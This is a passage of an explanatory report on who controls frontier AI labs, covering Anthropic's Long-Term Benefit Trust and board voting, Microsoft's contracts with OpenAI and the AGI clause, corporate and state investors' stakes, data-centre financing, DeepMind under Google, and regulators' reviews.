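Anthropic had only six directors when it went public, so its board could tie. Under the charter from before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied vote, according to loops. That would have let Dario Amodei approve the release even if all the Trust's directors objected. It is unconfirmed whether the listing charter kept this power, which neither La Nación nor a detailed Reuters report on the prospectus carried by KSL mentions. La Nación calls the seventh director's vote "potentially tie-breaking", but no one can cast that vote while the seat is empty.

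If the tie-break is gone, a tied vote would not stop managers who can release a model on their own authority. A tie would block the release if company policy required the board to approve it first, which would give the Trust's three directors a veto without a majority.

The trustees could also replace directors. If Hastings voted with the founders, the Trust could remove him and elect someone else, which would secure its third vote but not a fourth. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that the trustees cannot decide what directors or managers do from day to day. If they disagree with the directors, he said, they have to go to the effort of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority".

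Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because a single holder, the Trust, elects most of its board. Controlled companies do not need a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors, and KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The Trust's power to elect most of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the Trust its fourth director.

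The committee has good reason to help choose the seventh director, who has to work with both sides and could otherwise turn the Trust's nominees into a bloc. But the founders could refuse every candidate and leave the seat empty. If Amodei still has a tie-break, an empty seat would help him as much as a friendly director would. The Trust could embarrass the founders by announcing that they had rejected a qualified nominee, and now that Anthropic is a listed company, its shareholders would probably ask why.

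Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both are Trust directors by loops' count, so Trust directors may learn of a dangerous result early. KSL's report does not mention any power for the committee to halt a release, and its two members could not outvote the rest of the board.

Dismissing the chief executive would be harder still. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can act only through the directors it elects. All three of them and the seventh director would have to agree, and the Trust would then face the problem OpenAI had in 2023 if the other founders and much of the staff wanted Amodei back. According to TIME, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, during OpenAI's crisis whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

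The 2026 structure makes his answer more convincing than it was then. A sudden dismissal now needs the vote of a director whom the founders' side has accepted, or of a founder-elected director who changes sides. But this also makes it hardest for the Trust to act when the founders are united and wrong. The founders have ceded three board seats and a share in choosing a fourth, which is less than Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* suggested in July 2023, when it reported that they were ceding control of the board to outside experts.

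### Was the Trust powerless?

The longest dispute about the Trust is over whether shareholders can override it. In 2024 Stein-Perlman argued on his website, AI Lab Watch, that Anthropic's shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the rules. The company cited the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety ahead of profit, but had never shown that the Trust could act against shareholders' wishes. If Amazon, Google and a few other investors could dissolve the Trust after a decision they disliked, the trustees might never make one.

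The designers had disclosed the power he was worried about. The Trust's "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers defended this as protection for shareholders against the trustees' conduct. Nobody in 2023 knew how trustees with no financial stake and no voters to answer to would behave, and investors were more likely to put billions of dollars into the company if they could change the Trust should it go badly wrong. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as people gained experience with the Trust and as more powerful technology made a firm commitment more important.

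Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter, who criticized mission guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, considered Anthropic the better model mainly because a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust arrangement. Stein-Perlman agreed that investors had this power but saw it as a drawback.

He became less critical as he learned more. After reading that the Trust would soon elect three of five directors, he stopped worrying about the unpublished milestones for handing over the seats, but he still worried about investors' power. He then obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that all his concerns still stood "in some form", but he counted finding nothing worse in the charter as a small point in Anthropic's favour.

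In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman read the charter to mean that the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away its powers before then. The company also had to give the Trust five days' notice before selling or transferring shares with at least half of the total vote. Stein-Perlman would have preferred notice for transfers of as little as 2%, because a series of smaller sales could shift control without triggering the rule.

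### Who can change or abolish it?

Later accounts of the override seem to contradict each other. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which software checks against the 2024 charter, reports that shareholders could change the Trust with 85% of the votes, up from 75%. Alternatively, the founders and preferred shareholders could change it together, which required 75% of the founders' voting stock. The entry also says the count excluded the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred shares. The site's automatic checks disagree on whether the higher figure took effect in November 2024 or a year later, so these figures are weak evidence even of the old rules.

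Loops found no such override in the charter Anthropic adopted in autumn 2026. The charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into an ordinary one only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. thezvi then found in the October prospectus that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them.

These accounts are largely compatible, because the Trust's share and the Trust itself have separate rules, so an override can exist even if the charter does not contain one. If Ana gave her voting share in the bakery to a group of neighbours, the bakery's charter might forbid anyone to take the share from the group, while the group's own rules let Ben and the bakers dissolve the group. Similarly, Anthropic's charter protects the Class T share, and a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who hold it. Loops concluded that any power to abolish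 the Trust must be in that agreement, which was not public at the time.

Thezvi's reading is the best of the three on the rules since the listing, because he worked from the prospectus and the others used older documents. It also offers a likely explanation for the Class E shares, which carry no financial rights and no general vote but let employees vote on certain limited matters, probably including changes to the Trust. His summary gives no percentages, so it does not show how many employees the founders would have to persuade.

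The founders' power to block changes is clearer. If changing the Trust still takes about 85% of the general vote, the founders can block any change with their 61%. They can also block it if the count leaves out the Class F share, because they own about 22% of the Class A shares and it takes only about 15% to stop an 85% vote. Under either count, public investors who lost money on a cautious decision could not dissolve the Trust without the founders.

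This answers much of Stein-Perlman's original criticism, which was about investors. Amazon and Google now hold shares without general votes, and the other investors cannot match the founders' votes. But it also removes most of what Fried and Reiter liked, since investors can no longer overrule the Trust unless the founders join them. If thezvi is right, the managers the Trust is supposed to watch, together with their employees, are now best able to overrule it.

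The founders would need employees' support to abolish the Trust, which protects it to some extent. Many people joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they might refuse to help if the Trust had blocked a dangerous model. But they might also side with the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023. OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave, while Anthropic's may be able to settle a similar dispute by voting.

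The listing may have tested how firmly the trustees defend the Trust's power. Loops describes four seats that the Trust filled under the old charter and mentions no committee with a veto over any of them. If the condition on the seventh seat was new, it weakened the Trust. On Stein-Perlman's reading, Anthropic could not do that without the Trust's consent, so the trustees would have agreed to the change. They may have judged that seven founders with a record of concern about AI would protect the mission better than public shareholders, or they may have had little choice if the listing depended on the change. Neither the trustees nor Anthropic is known to have explained the decision.

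The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) lists a conflict between the trustees and the founders among the less clear parts of the prospectus. Its columnist asked what would happen if the trustees tried to correct the company's course because they believed the founders had lost their devotion to safety. Anthropic declined to comment, citing legal limits on what a company may say while selling shares to the public.

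### After the founders

The founders' special share expires about three years after the number of founders at Anthropic falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times. In that period, one or two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote. After the share expires, public shareholders will elect the directors the Trust does not choose, and thezvi expects the Trust to become the dominant power in the company.

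Anthropic's board will then split into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term. On a seven-member board, the groups might have two, two and three members. Someone who bought most of the voting shares would usually need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors those shares elect. Large American companies have mostly abandoned such staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. KSL's report connects the choice to Anthropic's long-standing worry about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands.

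Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission gets the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions largely let the board decide how to balance profit against the public interest, so the new holder could elect directors who put much more weight on profit.

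## What do the corporations that finance the labs get?

In return for financing the labs, Amazon, Google and Microsoft get a mixture of shares, a cut of sales, rights to the models, and promises from the labs to buy enormous amounts of computing power from them. Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no general voting rights, and Microsoft cannot appoint any of OpenAI's directors, but the deals give these companies influence, mostly over where a lab runs its models and how fast it has to grow.

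### Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI's for-profit business in 2019. In return, it became the exclusive provider of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI agreed to run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito. Some of the investment could therefore return to Microsoft as payment for computing power.

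By 2023 Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion. Its planning documents from early that year set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times that amount, according to Mint's report from the Musk trial, *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. The two companies have since rewritten their contract twice.

| Term | 2019 to 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
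| Microsoft's stake | A claim on capped profits | About 27% of the shares | No new shares; 24% by September after dilution |
| Revenue share OpenAI pays | Reportedly 20% of sales | Continues until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Through 2032, including AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
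| Sales through rival clouds | No | Some products | All products |
| Computing power | Azure only | OpenAI buys $250 billion more from Azure and may use other suppliers | Azure remains the main cloud, and products normally launch there first |

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when the recapitalization closed. New investors had already diluted the stake, which would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's latest funding rounds (OpenAI, 2025). It fell to about 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September. According to its annual report, Microsoft had by then paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised, and its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage of the shares. It would therefore not necessarily receive a quarter of the proceeds if OpenAI were wound up.

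Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology may be worth as much as its shares. It covers models and products, including the weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever has them run a model. Microsoft also has narrower rights to OpenAI's research, meaning models built only for research or internal use and the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's summary, the terms require "appropriate safety guardrails" for models that come after AGI. The summary does not define these guardrails, and it leaves open whether Microsoft could deploy a model whose release the Foundation's safety committee had halted.

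Exclusivity caused the next dispute. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal that brought OpenAI's technology to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft considered suing both companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Quartz (2026), but never did. Instead, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence, but it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own sales. Its income from OpenAI's sales also no longer depends on what counts as AGI.

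### Who can declare AGI?

Under the structure OpenAI described in 2023, the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI systems. This was meant to let the nonprofit keep the most powerful technology from a company that answered to shareholders. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors.

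The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since doing so could free it from obligations to Microsoft, its largest investor. Fortune (2025) reported that this worried Microsoft. Microsoft had the opposite incentive, to deny that any system qualified as AGI.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members or specify a test for them to apply. A verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to research methods, but Microsoft would have kept its licence to OpenAI's models, including AGI, through 2032. The clause had therefore already lost its original purpose of keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence.

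The April 2026 amendment then made the revenue share "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, read this as the end of the AGI clause, as did The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. That reading is correct for the revenue share and for exclusivity.

Two smaller effects of an AGI declaration may remain, because OpenAI's April announcement does not mention them. Under the October terms, Microsoft's research rights end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft must also stay within limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before a declaration, although those limits are far above what today's leading models need. A declaration would no longer determine who controls AGI or who gets paid for it, but if these terms still apply, it could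 end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest methods a few years early.

### One year's revenue share in dollars

The reported rate is 20%, though neither company has publicly confirmed it. At that rate, OpenAI owed about $2.6 billion on its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, despite its heavy loss that year.

Leaked documents put Microsoft's net receipts from revenue sharing lower, at $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025, a pace of about $1.15 billion a year, according to Ámbito. Much of the gap is probably due to the share of some of its own sales that Microsoft was then still paying OpenAI, which the net figure subtracts. Those payments have stopped, so the same $13 billion of OpenAI's sales would now bring Microsoft the full $2.6 billion.

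*The Information* reported that the new cap is $38 billion, which Reuters could not verify. At 20%, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of sales. If sales stayed at the 2025 level, the payments would end in 2030 long before they reached the cap. If sales averaged $50 billion a year, OpenAI would reach it in a little under four years. (It isn't public whether payments from before April 2026 count.)

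Microsoft earns much more from cloud computing. Its revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 was $24.1 billion, including the revenue share. Most of that must have been for computing, because for the share to make up even half, OpenAI would have needed sales of about $60 billion in those twelve months, more than four times its 2025 revenue.

In the following quarter, Microsoft took in another $10 billion from OpenAI, almost 11% of its total revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That was more than its revenue from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). The $10 billion is revenue, not profit, since Microsoft has to pay to build and power the data centres. OpenAI also still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, so Microsoft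 is exposed as a creditor as well as a shareholder.

### The companies that own part of Anthropic

Anthropic has raised money from several large technology companies, most of which also sell it computing power or make the chips it uses.

| Company | Stake after the listing | Investment | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%, without general votes | $13 billion since 2023, with an option to invest $20 billion more | Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 |
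| Google | 13.7%, without general votes | Several rounds since 2023, including $10 billion at the listing | Supplies chips and cloud services |
| Microsoft | Under 5%; exact figure not disclosed | Part of a joint pledge with Nvidia of up to $15 billion; more at the listing | Anthropic committed $30 billion |
| Nvidia | Under 5%; exact figure not disclosed | Part of the same pledge; $10 billion at the listing | Supplies chips |

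The joint pledge dates from November 2025, according to *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* on the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg. Nvidia's $10 billion purchase at the listing may have fulfilled part of the pledge.

Amazon and Google made much of their investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. That price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). At $2.09, a billion dollars of notes converts into about 478 million shares, worth nearly $40 billion at the offer price of $83. At $5.05, the same notes convert into shares worth about $16 billion.

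These gains show up in the investors' accounts well before they sell anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. In the spring quarter, Microsoft (2026) booked a $3.2 billion gain on its smaller stake. The same notes produce a loss at Anthropic, because a promise to hand over shares at $2.09 becomes more expensive as the share price rises. That is the main reason for Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, far more than it spent.

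Amazon would hold 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, but it chose to keep an ownership cap in place, Asianet Newsable reported. Press accounts put that cap at 12%, which is hard to reconcile with its 14.7% stake. The cap may count only some of the shares or apply only to certain conversions. Google's cap is 14.99%. Earlier court papers in a Google antitrust case showed a 14% stake, a 15% limit and no voting rights, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

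At the listing, seven companies also bought $26 billion of shares directly from Anthropic at the public offer price. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought the rest, according to the Russian trade site Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. All seven sell chips, memory or cloud services that Anthropic or its suppliers need, so some of the money is likely to return to them as orders. The shares they bought came to about 2.4% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, so the purchase alone gives none of them much power as an owner.

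### Influence without votes

NDTV Profit, citing the registration statement, reported that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic's board meetings. To change Anthropic's behaviour, Amazon would have to use its position as a supplier.

A lab short of computing power must choose between training new models and serving customers, and whoever controls its next supply of chips influences that choice. Anthropic warned investors that its dependence on a few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest" and could reduce its access to computing. According to the Reuters account in Business Standard, the cloud companies sell competing models and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate chips.

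Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through these companies. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue, or about $7.8 billion, came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company that promoted its own model more heavily could hurt Anthropic without breaking any contract.

Financing terms can also push a lab to grow. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. No comparable instalment is known to depend on a safety test.

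The minimum payments may matter most, because they put pressure on the board even if nobody at Amazon makes a threat. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power, and make up any shortfall in cash. This averages about $11 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If the Trust's directors wanted to stop a release, the managers could fairly object that Anthropic would lose the sales and still owe Amazon the money.

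The corporations also depend on the labs. Amazon has built a data centre campus, Rainier, to train and run Anthropic's models, and its 14.7% stake in Anthropic was worth about 5% of Amazon's own market value at the listing. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would damage its own investment and lose a very large customer. Anthropic can also turn to Google's chips and Microsoft's cloud, though moving work of this size can take months. OpenAI had fewer alternatives to Microsoft during the crisis of November 2023. Suppliers have the most power over a lab when there are few of them and the lab has to act quickly.

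### Who owns Stargate, and who owes its debts?

Stargate began in January 2025 as a joint venture to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States, with a plan to spend $500 billion over four years. The announcement named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX as the first shareholders. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. *The Information* reported at the time that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion for a 40% stake.

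Those contributions are small compared with $500 billion because the partners planned to borrow much of the rest. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and its owners put in $2 billion. Lenders supply the other $8 billion and take the building and its rent as security. A lab that owns 40% has put in $800 million. If the project fails, the lab can lose that money and may still owe rent under its lease, but it does not owe the lenders their $8 billion unless it has guaranteed the loan.

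OpenAI has also used the Stargate name for projects with other owners. At the first large site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its financial partners own the buildings and borrowed to construct them. Oracle rents the site and sells the computing power to OpenAI. The developers and Oracle therefore owe much of the debt, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to expand its data centres. These companies depend on OpenAI's payments, although OpenAI may not owe their lenders anything directly.

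Anthropic has a similar but less well-known arrangement. A separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer Cape Fear Advisors, reports that this company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom helps design the chips and was one of the buyers in the private placement. Broadcom would be in serious trouble if Anthropic stopped making its lease payments, yet it elects none of Anthropic's directors.

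Stargate's announced terms don't give the venture a say over which models OpenAI trains or releases. Its partners own buildings and chips and hold contracts. They can still affect OpenAI's plans by finishing a site late, refusing to finance the next one or insisting on long leases, which OpenAI must earn enough revenue to pay.

### DeepMind and full ownership

DeepMind has no outside financiers because Google bought all of it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders, who had started the London company four years earlier, worried about who would control very powerful AI, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the sale. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a written agreement from the time of the sale would give that board control of any AGI DeepMind built. Google never published the names of the board's members.

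DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring without granting it. The newspaper also reported that a review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

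Google had good commercial reasons to refuse DeepMind a nonprofit structure. DeepMind had lost money for years, and its parent had waived about £1.1 billion of its debts in 2019. Under a nonprofit structure, Google would have had to keep paying for research it no longer controlled. The founders had their best chance to demand one before they sold the company, when they could still refuse to sell.

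Other attempts at outside oversight were brief, and the bodies involved depended on Google for their existence. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health work. The panel published critical reports, but it was disbanded after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the health team. In 2019 Google dissolved its own external advisory council on AI after about a week because of protests over some of its members.

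DeepMind's leaders still had influence under Google's full ownership. In 2023 Google merged its other main AI research group into DeepMind and put Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, in charge of the combined group. This gave him more say over Google's AI than he might have had at an independent DeepMind. But Google's management can remove him, and no outside body can enforce the promises that came with the sale.

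### Did regulators find that the stakes confer control?

British merger law recognises several levels of control. A company with "material influence", the lowest level, can affect another company's commercial policy. A company with "de facto control", a higher level, can in practice decide that policy, even with less than half the votes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can review a deal that moves a company from one level to the next.

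The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, just after Altman's return. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. The partnership therefore fell outside merger review. Microsoft had also given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the relationship. Microsoft records its OpenAI stake by the equity method, which accountants use for investments that bring significant influence without control, and this is consistent with the CMA's view.

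The CMA reached a different conclusion about Google's stake in Anthropic, finding in November 2024 that Google had not acquired even material influence. Two months earlier, it had closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small for a review. That decision is therefore weak evidence about Amazon's influence.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to collect information to study the same three partnerships, and did not bring a case. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained some consultation, control and exclusivity rights, shares of revenue, and access to sensitive business and technical information. The staff warned that the deals could make it costly for a lab to change suppliers and could limit other developers' access to computing power.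 They did not conclude that any of the three investors controlled a lab or had broken the law.

These findings predate OpenAI's recapitalization, the end of Microsoft's exclusivity and Anthropic's largest computing contracts. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI has probably weakened, and Anthropic now owes its suppliers much more than it did at the time of the CMA's review. The regulators were also assessing competition, and an investor can fall well short of control under merger law while still making it expensive for a lab to slow down.

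The US Justice Department made the strongest challenge to corporate investment in AI labs. In November 2024, after winning its case over Google's search monopoly, it proposed that a court make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

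## What do governments get from stakes and revenue shares?

Governments also finance the labs, mostly through investment funds that Gulf states own or back. The funds' shares carry too few votes to decide anything, but two of those states have also secured plans for large data centres in their own countries. The US government has instead invested in the labs' suppliers. It owns part of the chip maker Intel and claims a percentage of some chip sales to China. By late November 2026 it had announced no stake in a frontier lab, although OpenAI has offered it one.

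### State funds in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The most active state investor is MGX. An Abu Dhabi government council set it up in March 2024, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

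| State investor | Lab | Known investments | Known benefits besides returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | A 2025 round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion; co-led a $122 billion round in 2026 | Stargate UAE, a data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Rounds of February and May 2026 | None known |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI | xAI's last round before the SpaceX merger | None known |
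| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Rounds of September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 | None known |
| Qatar Investment Authority and Oman Investment Authority | xAI | Round of December 2024 | None known |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $3 billion in early 2026 | A planned data centre in Saudi Arabia |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | More than $4.5 billion since 2025 | None known |

Most of these investors have not published what they paid. The National (2025) described MGX's 2025 purchase of OpenAI shares only as a major investment, and MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI* gave the total for the $122 billion round but not MGX's part of it. MGX also co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet*, 2026). Three months later, MGX and Temasek, a Singaporean state investor, joined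 a $65 billion round that GIC helped to lead (GIC, 2026). Zawya lists Qatar's three investments in Anthropic without amounts.

Humain is an exception. Fortune (2026) reported that the company, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion funding round. Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder, but its xAI shares then became shares in SpaceX, which Musk controls.

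The funds have little formal power at the other two labs either. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so MGX's shares do not entitle it to a seat. Anthropic's prospectus names only Amazon and Alphabet as large shareholders and, according to Asianet Newsable, does not name those with less than 5%. The state funds probably hold Anthropic's Class A shares, since Anthropic issued its non-voting shares mainly to business partners. However, the founders' special share outvotes all the Class A shares together. None of Anthropic's six directors at the time of its listing came from a state fund.

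A private contract might still give a fund information or a right to be consulted. EnterpriseAM wrote in early 2026 that it was unclear whether MGX would get board seats, which would give it inside information about several rival companies. According to Semafor, MGX does not regard this as a conflict because it thinks OpenAI is strongest with consumers and Anthropic with businesses. Owning part of all three labs could make MGX less concerned about a delay at one, since some of the lost customers would go to the other two.

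These governments may value local data centres more than shareholder votes. The Stargate UAE data centre project involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group that helped to launch MGX. In November 2025 xAI and Humain announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, a few months before Humain invested in xAI. Neither lab has described its data centre as a condition of the investment. But hosting a lab's computers gives a state powers that a shareholder with 1% of the votes lacks. It can tax and regulate the computers and, in a dispute, interfere with their power supply.

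Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, also has a state investor. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, joined the company's first funding round in 2023 and invested again in September 2025. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the 2025 round, paying €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. Bpifrance's stake is smaller and is not known to carry a veto. Bpifrance and Mistral are also partners with MGX and Nvidia in a planned data centre campus near Paris, so France too is combining a small stake with domestic computing power.

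### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024, citing national security. But when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares that spring, a company owned by Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, bought about $500 million of them.

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told employees in a Slack message that Anthropic would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar. He conceded that the money would probably enrich dictators, but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow. His main argument was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State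 Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, the company would accept only narrow, purely financial deals that gave the investors no hold over its technology.

The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier position that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Taking Gulf investment is compatible with that position if the Gulf states get only dividends and a rising share price, but not if they also gain influence. Amodei wrote that investors who might also fund the next round would have some soft power, which would make their later requests harder to refuse.

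Qatar invested that September, and MGX followed in February. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic kept to its financial terms. No Gulf director joined its board, and it has not announced a Gulf data centre like OpenAI's.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic needed the money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $112.4 billion in cash, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. By then it could probably have replaced the Gulf funds with other investors. Amodei could not have known that a year earlier, and Anthropic has reason to keep a lot of cash because it faces such large computing bills. Still, the argument that it had no choice looks weaker now than it did in 2025.

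### What the United States owns

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, days after President Trump called on the company's chief executive to resign. The $11.1 billion price in some accounts includes $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received. The government became Intel's largest shareholder but took no board seat, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

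The Intel investment has done very well on paper. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026, puts the stake at about $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion. It counts 43 federal deals for shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Analysts told the newspaper that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority.

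The government owns stakes in chip, mining, energy and quantum computing companies. Some supply the labs directly or indirectly, but a stake in Intel gives the government no vote on what OpenAI or Anthropic releases. In November Trump said he had considered a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most labs depend on. He told CNBC he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

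The government's percentage of chip sales also comes from suppliers. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. That December Trump allowed sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, for a 25% cut. New licensing terms followed in January 2026. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* puts the government's expected cut under them at 15% to 20%, below the 25% Trump announced.

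Lawyers objected to the first arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. The administration could answer that the companies agreed to pay. By January it had also found another way to collect money, a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, where chips bound for China must go for testing. An import tariff is easier to defend than an export tax, although a court might treat this one as an export tax if the chips are imported only to be re-exported. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest grounds to sue, but they wanted the licences and would risk losing them.

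These payments also give the government a reason to weaken its own export controls, which are meant to keep the best chips away from Chinese developers and the Chinese military. A 15% share of $10 billion in sales brings the Treasury $1.5 billion, which it would not receive if the government refused to license those sales.

### Proposals for a public wealth fund

Sam Altman suggested to Trump in 2025 that the public should own part of the AI companies. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt the technology, and pay its profits directly to citizens. OpenAI left it to policymakers and the companies to work out where the fund's initial money would come from.

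By July OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and the other American developers to give 5% as well. The plan would need no taxpayers' money because the companies would donate the shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, which puts the stake at 1% to 5%.

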